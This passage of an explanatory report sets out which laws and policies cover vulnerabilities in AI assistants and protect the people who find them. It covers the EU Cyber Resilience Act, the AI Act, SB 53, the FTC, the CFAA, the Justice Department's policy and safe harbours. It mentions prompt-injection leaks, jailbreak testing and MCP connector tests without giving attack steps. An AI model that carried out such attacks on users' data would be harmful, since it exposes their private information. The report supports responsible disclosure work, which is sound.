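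The CRA sets fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its main rules. Some parts of the law took effect early, but the article on fines did not.

### Does it cover a chatbot in a browser?

Under guidance the Commission issued in July 2026, the CRA covers software that users install and run on their own devices, but generally not software that runs elsewhere and that users only access. The table shows how this applies to common AI products.

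| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot used only in a browser | Generally not | It runs on the vendor's computers |
| The chatbot's phone app | Yes | The user installs it, and the vendor's servers count where the app needs them |
| Coding tool on a laptop | Yes | The user installs it |
| AI browser or browser extension | Yes | It runs on the user's device |

The same company can therefore have different duties for the same assistant, depending on where a flaw is. A phone app for ChatGPT or Claude is of little use without the model on the vendor's servers. The CRA treats a remote service like this as part of the app if the app's maker developed it or was responsible for its development. The CRA would therefore cover a flaw in servers that the app shares with the website. It would probably not cover a flaw found only in the website's code, such as the one that let attackers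 take over ChatGPT accounts through shared links.

Microsoft's Copilot preview leak affected both desktop and online Word. The desktop program is a covered product, but a version used only in a browser generally isn't, even though the user could lose the same data either way.

The CRA excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so a model from another company probably doesn't count as part of the coding tool that uses it. For example, the CRA would cover Cursor's editor and the servers Cursor built for it, but probably not, as part of that editor, a model that Cursor bought access to from Anthropic. The same model probably would count as part of Claude Code, because Anthropic makes both.

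The European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The guidance also awaits formal adoption in all the EU's languages, according to *European Commission guidance on the CRA* on cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide.

Some security rules do apply to browser-based services. The EU's NIS2 directive requires medium-sized and large providers of cloud services, including software offered over the internet, to manage security risks and report significant incidents. The EU's data protection law requires companies to notify an authority within 72 hours of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Both reporting duties apply only after an incident or breach, so a finder's demonstration on their own accounts would not normally trigger them.

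### Laws on AI incidents

The EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York also require incident reports, but these laws were written mainly for serious harm.

Under the AI Act, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to someone's health or property, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, and developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report such incidents. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027. A theft of private messages might qualify, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but a flaw that could leak messages and hasn't done so would not.

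California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers "critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, covers similar dangers and is due to take effect in January 2027.

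| Law | Usual deadline for reporting | Does an unexploited flaw in a consumer assistant trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours for the first warning | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, less for the gravest incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Without undue delay | No |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
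| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | No |

These laws could have covered few of the leaks described in earlier sections. Their narrow scope is partly a reasonable choice, since authorities would struggle to read a report about every successful prompt injection. But it also means a regulator may hear nothing about a dangerous flaw while a vendor spends months deciding whether to fix it.

### What applies in the United States

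The US has no equivalent of the CRA for consumer software in general. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose practices are unfair or deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Because the harm only has to be likely, the FTC could in principle act over a flaw that nobody has exploited.

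The FTC has used this power against companies that mishandled security reports. In 2013, it accused the phone maker HTC of failings that included having no adequate process for receiving and addressing researchers' reports of vulnerabilities. A year later, it said a researcher had warned the ticket seller Fandango about a flaw in its app. Fandango's customer service system misclassified the warning as a password reset request, sent an automated reply and marked the matter as resolved. Both companies settled with the FTC.

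Neither case involved an AI model. The test fits a hidden leak in an assistant fairly well, because users cannot avoid a flaw they can't see. A vendor could reply that no complete remedy for prompt injection exists and that the product's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. That reply would be weaker if the vendor had left open an image channel it could easily have closed. But the FTC chooses which cases to bring and usually acts long after the event, so a finder can't count on it to speed up a particular fix.

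Federal guidance on handling reports, including the CISA guide described earlier, is voluntary for private companies. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended a new centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies and the government could share information about threats to AI security. It also called for federal agencies to tell the private sector about the AI vulnerabilities they know of. The plan gives instructions to government agencies and creates no reporting duty for vendors, so Longpre and colleagues overstate its effect when they cite it as one of the frameworks beginning to mandate incident reporting.

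In Congress, the 2026 proposal to write CISA's responsibility for the CVE list into law wouldn't set a deadline for fixes.

### What protects a finder?

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone goes beyond their access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as other people's files, but not merely by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. This helps a finder who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account, though the Court left open whether a written policy alone can put part of a system off limits.

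The Justice Department told federal prosecutors in May 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, the research must be designed to avoid harm, and the finder must use the results mainly to improve security or safety. Searching for flaws to extort the owners of the affected systems is not good-faith research under the policy.

This policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and the department can change it. It also refers to testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". That clearly includes an email leak, but it is less clear whether it includes a model giving racist answers or helping with a weapon.

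Copyright law creates similar uncertainty. Section 1201 of the US copyright code restricts breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. It already has an exemption for good-faith security research, and researchers asked for another to cover studies of bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress followed the Copyright Office's advice and refused it. The Office found too little evidence that Section 1201 itself was holding the research back, since many of the obstacles came from account bans and companies' terms of service. The refusal left researchers without the clear permission they had asked for, though it didn't make testing AI models illegal.

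Terms of service are often a more immediate problem than prosecution. AI companies commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what a jailbreak test does. A company can close a violator's account without going to court. An academic who loses access to a model may have to abandon a study, even if no prosecutor would pursue the case.

A safe harbour can remove much of this risk. But many safe harbours cover only the flaws included in the company's security programme, so they may not protect someone testing for jailbreaks or harmful content. HackerOne introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 to fill this gap. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI testing and to relax conflicting terms of service. It protects finders only when they test those companies' systems.

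Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. These include following the company's disclosure procedure and not deliberately accessing users' private data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed, but Meta has declined.

The CRA does less for finders than for users. It encourages EU countries to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but doesn't require either. Merely notifying a CSIRT or ENISA about a vulnerability must not increase the reporter's liability, but this protection doesn't cover the testing that came before the report. Finders who fear a hostile response can ask a CSIRT to pass their report to the manufacturer anonymously.

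### Which tests remain risky?

The safest test uses only made-up data and two accounts the finder owns, and it follows the vendor's published rules. Finders can demonstrate most prompt injection leaks this way. Legal risk increases when a test affects other people or produces material that is dangerous in itself.

A finder who discovers that a chatbot shows strangers' conversations may want to open several to prove how serious the leak is. Opening each one could count as unauthorised access and break privacy law. Safe harbours typically require finders to stop once they encounter other users' data, keep no more than they need for the report and delete it afterwards. A company can't give permission on behalf of the people whose messages leaked.

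Someone who finds a flaw in a shared component, such as a connector, may want to show that the flaw can be exploited on real websites, but the connector's maker can't authorise tests on its customers' computers. Anyone repeating OX Security's MCP tests on live services would need permission from each service, or would have to install the software on their own computer and test it there.

**Harmful content.** Asking a model for dangerous instructions through one's own account looks less like breaking into a computer, but it can break the terms of service. Publishing the answer could also help someone cause harm. Tests that could produce sexual images of children carry a much greater risk, because even keeping the evidence may be a crime, and a company's safe harbour can't make that legal. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database's form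 gave guidance on such material, though Google sends people to a separate page for reporting illegal content.

Asking whether a company pays for reports is normal, but threatening to publish a flaw unless the company pays can be extortion, and it forfeits the protection of the Justice Department's policy. A finder who sets a publication deadline should therefore keep it separate from any discussion of a reward.
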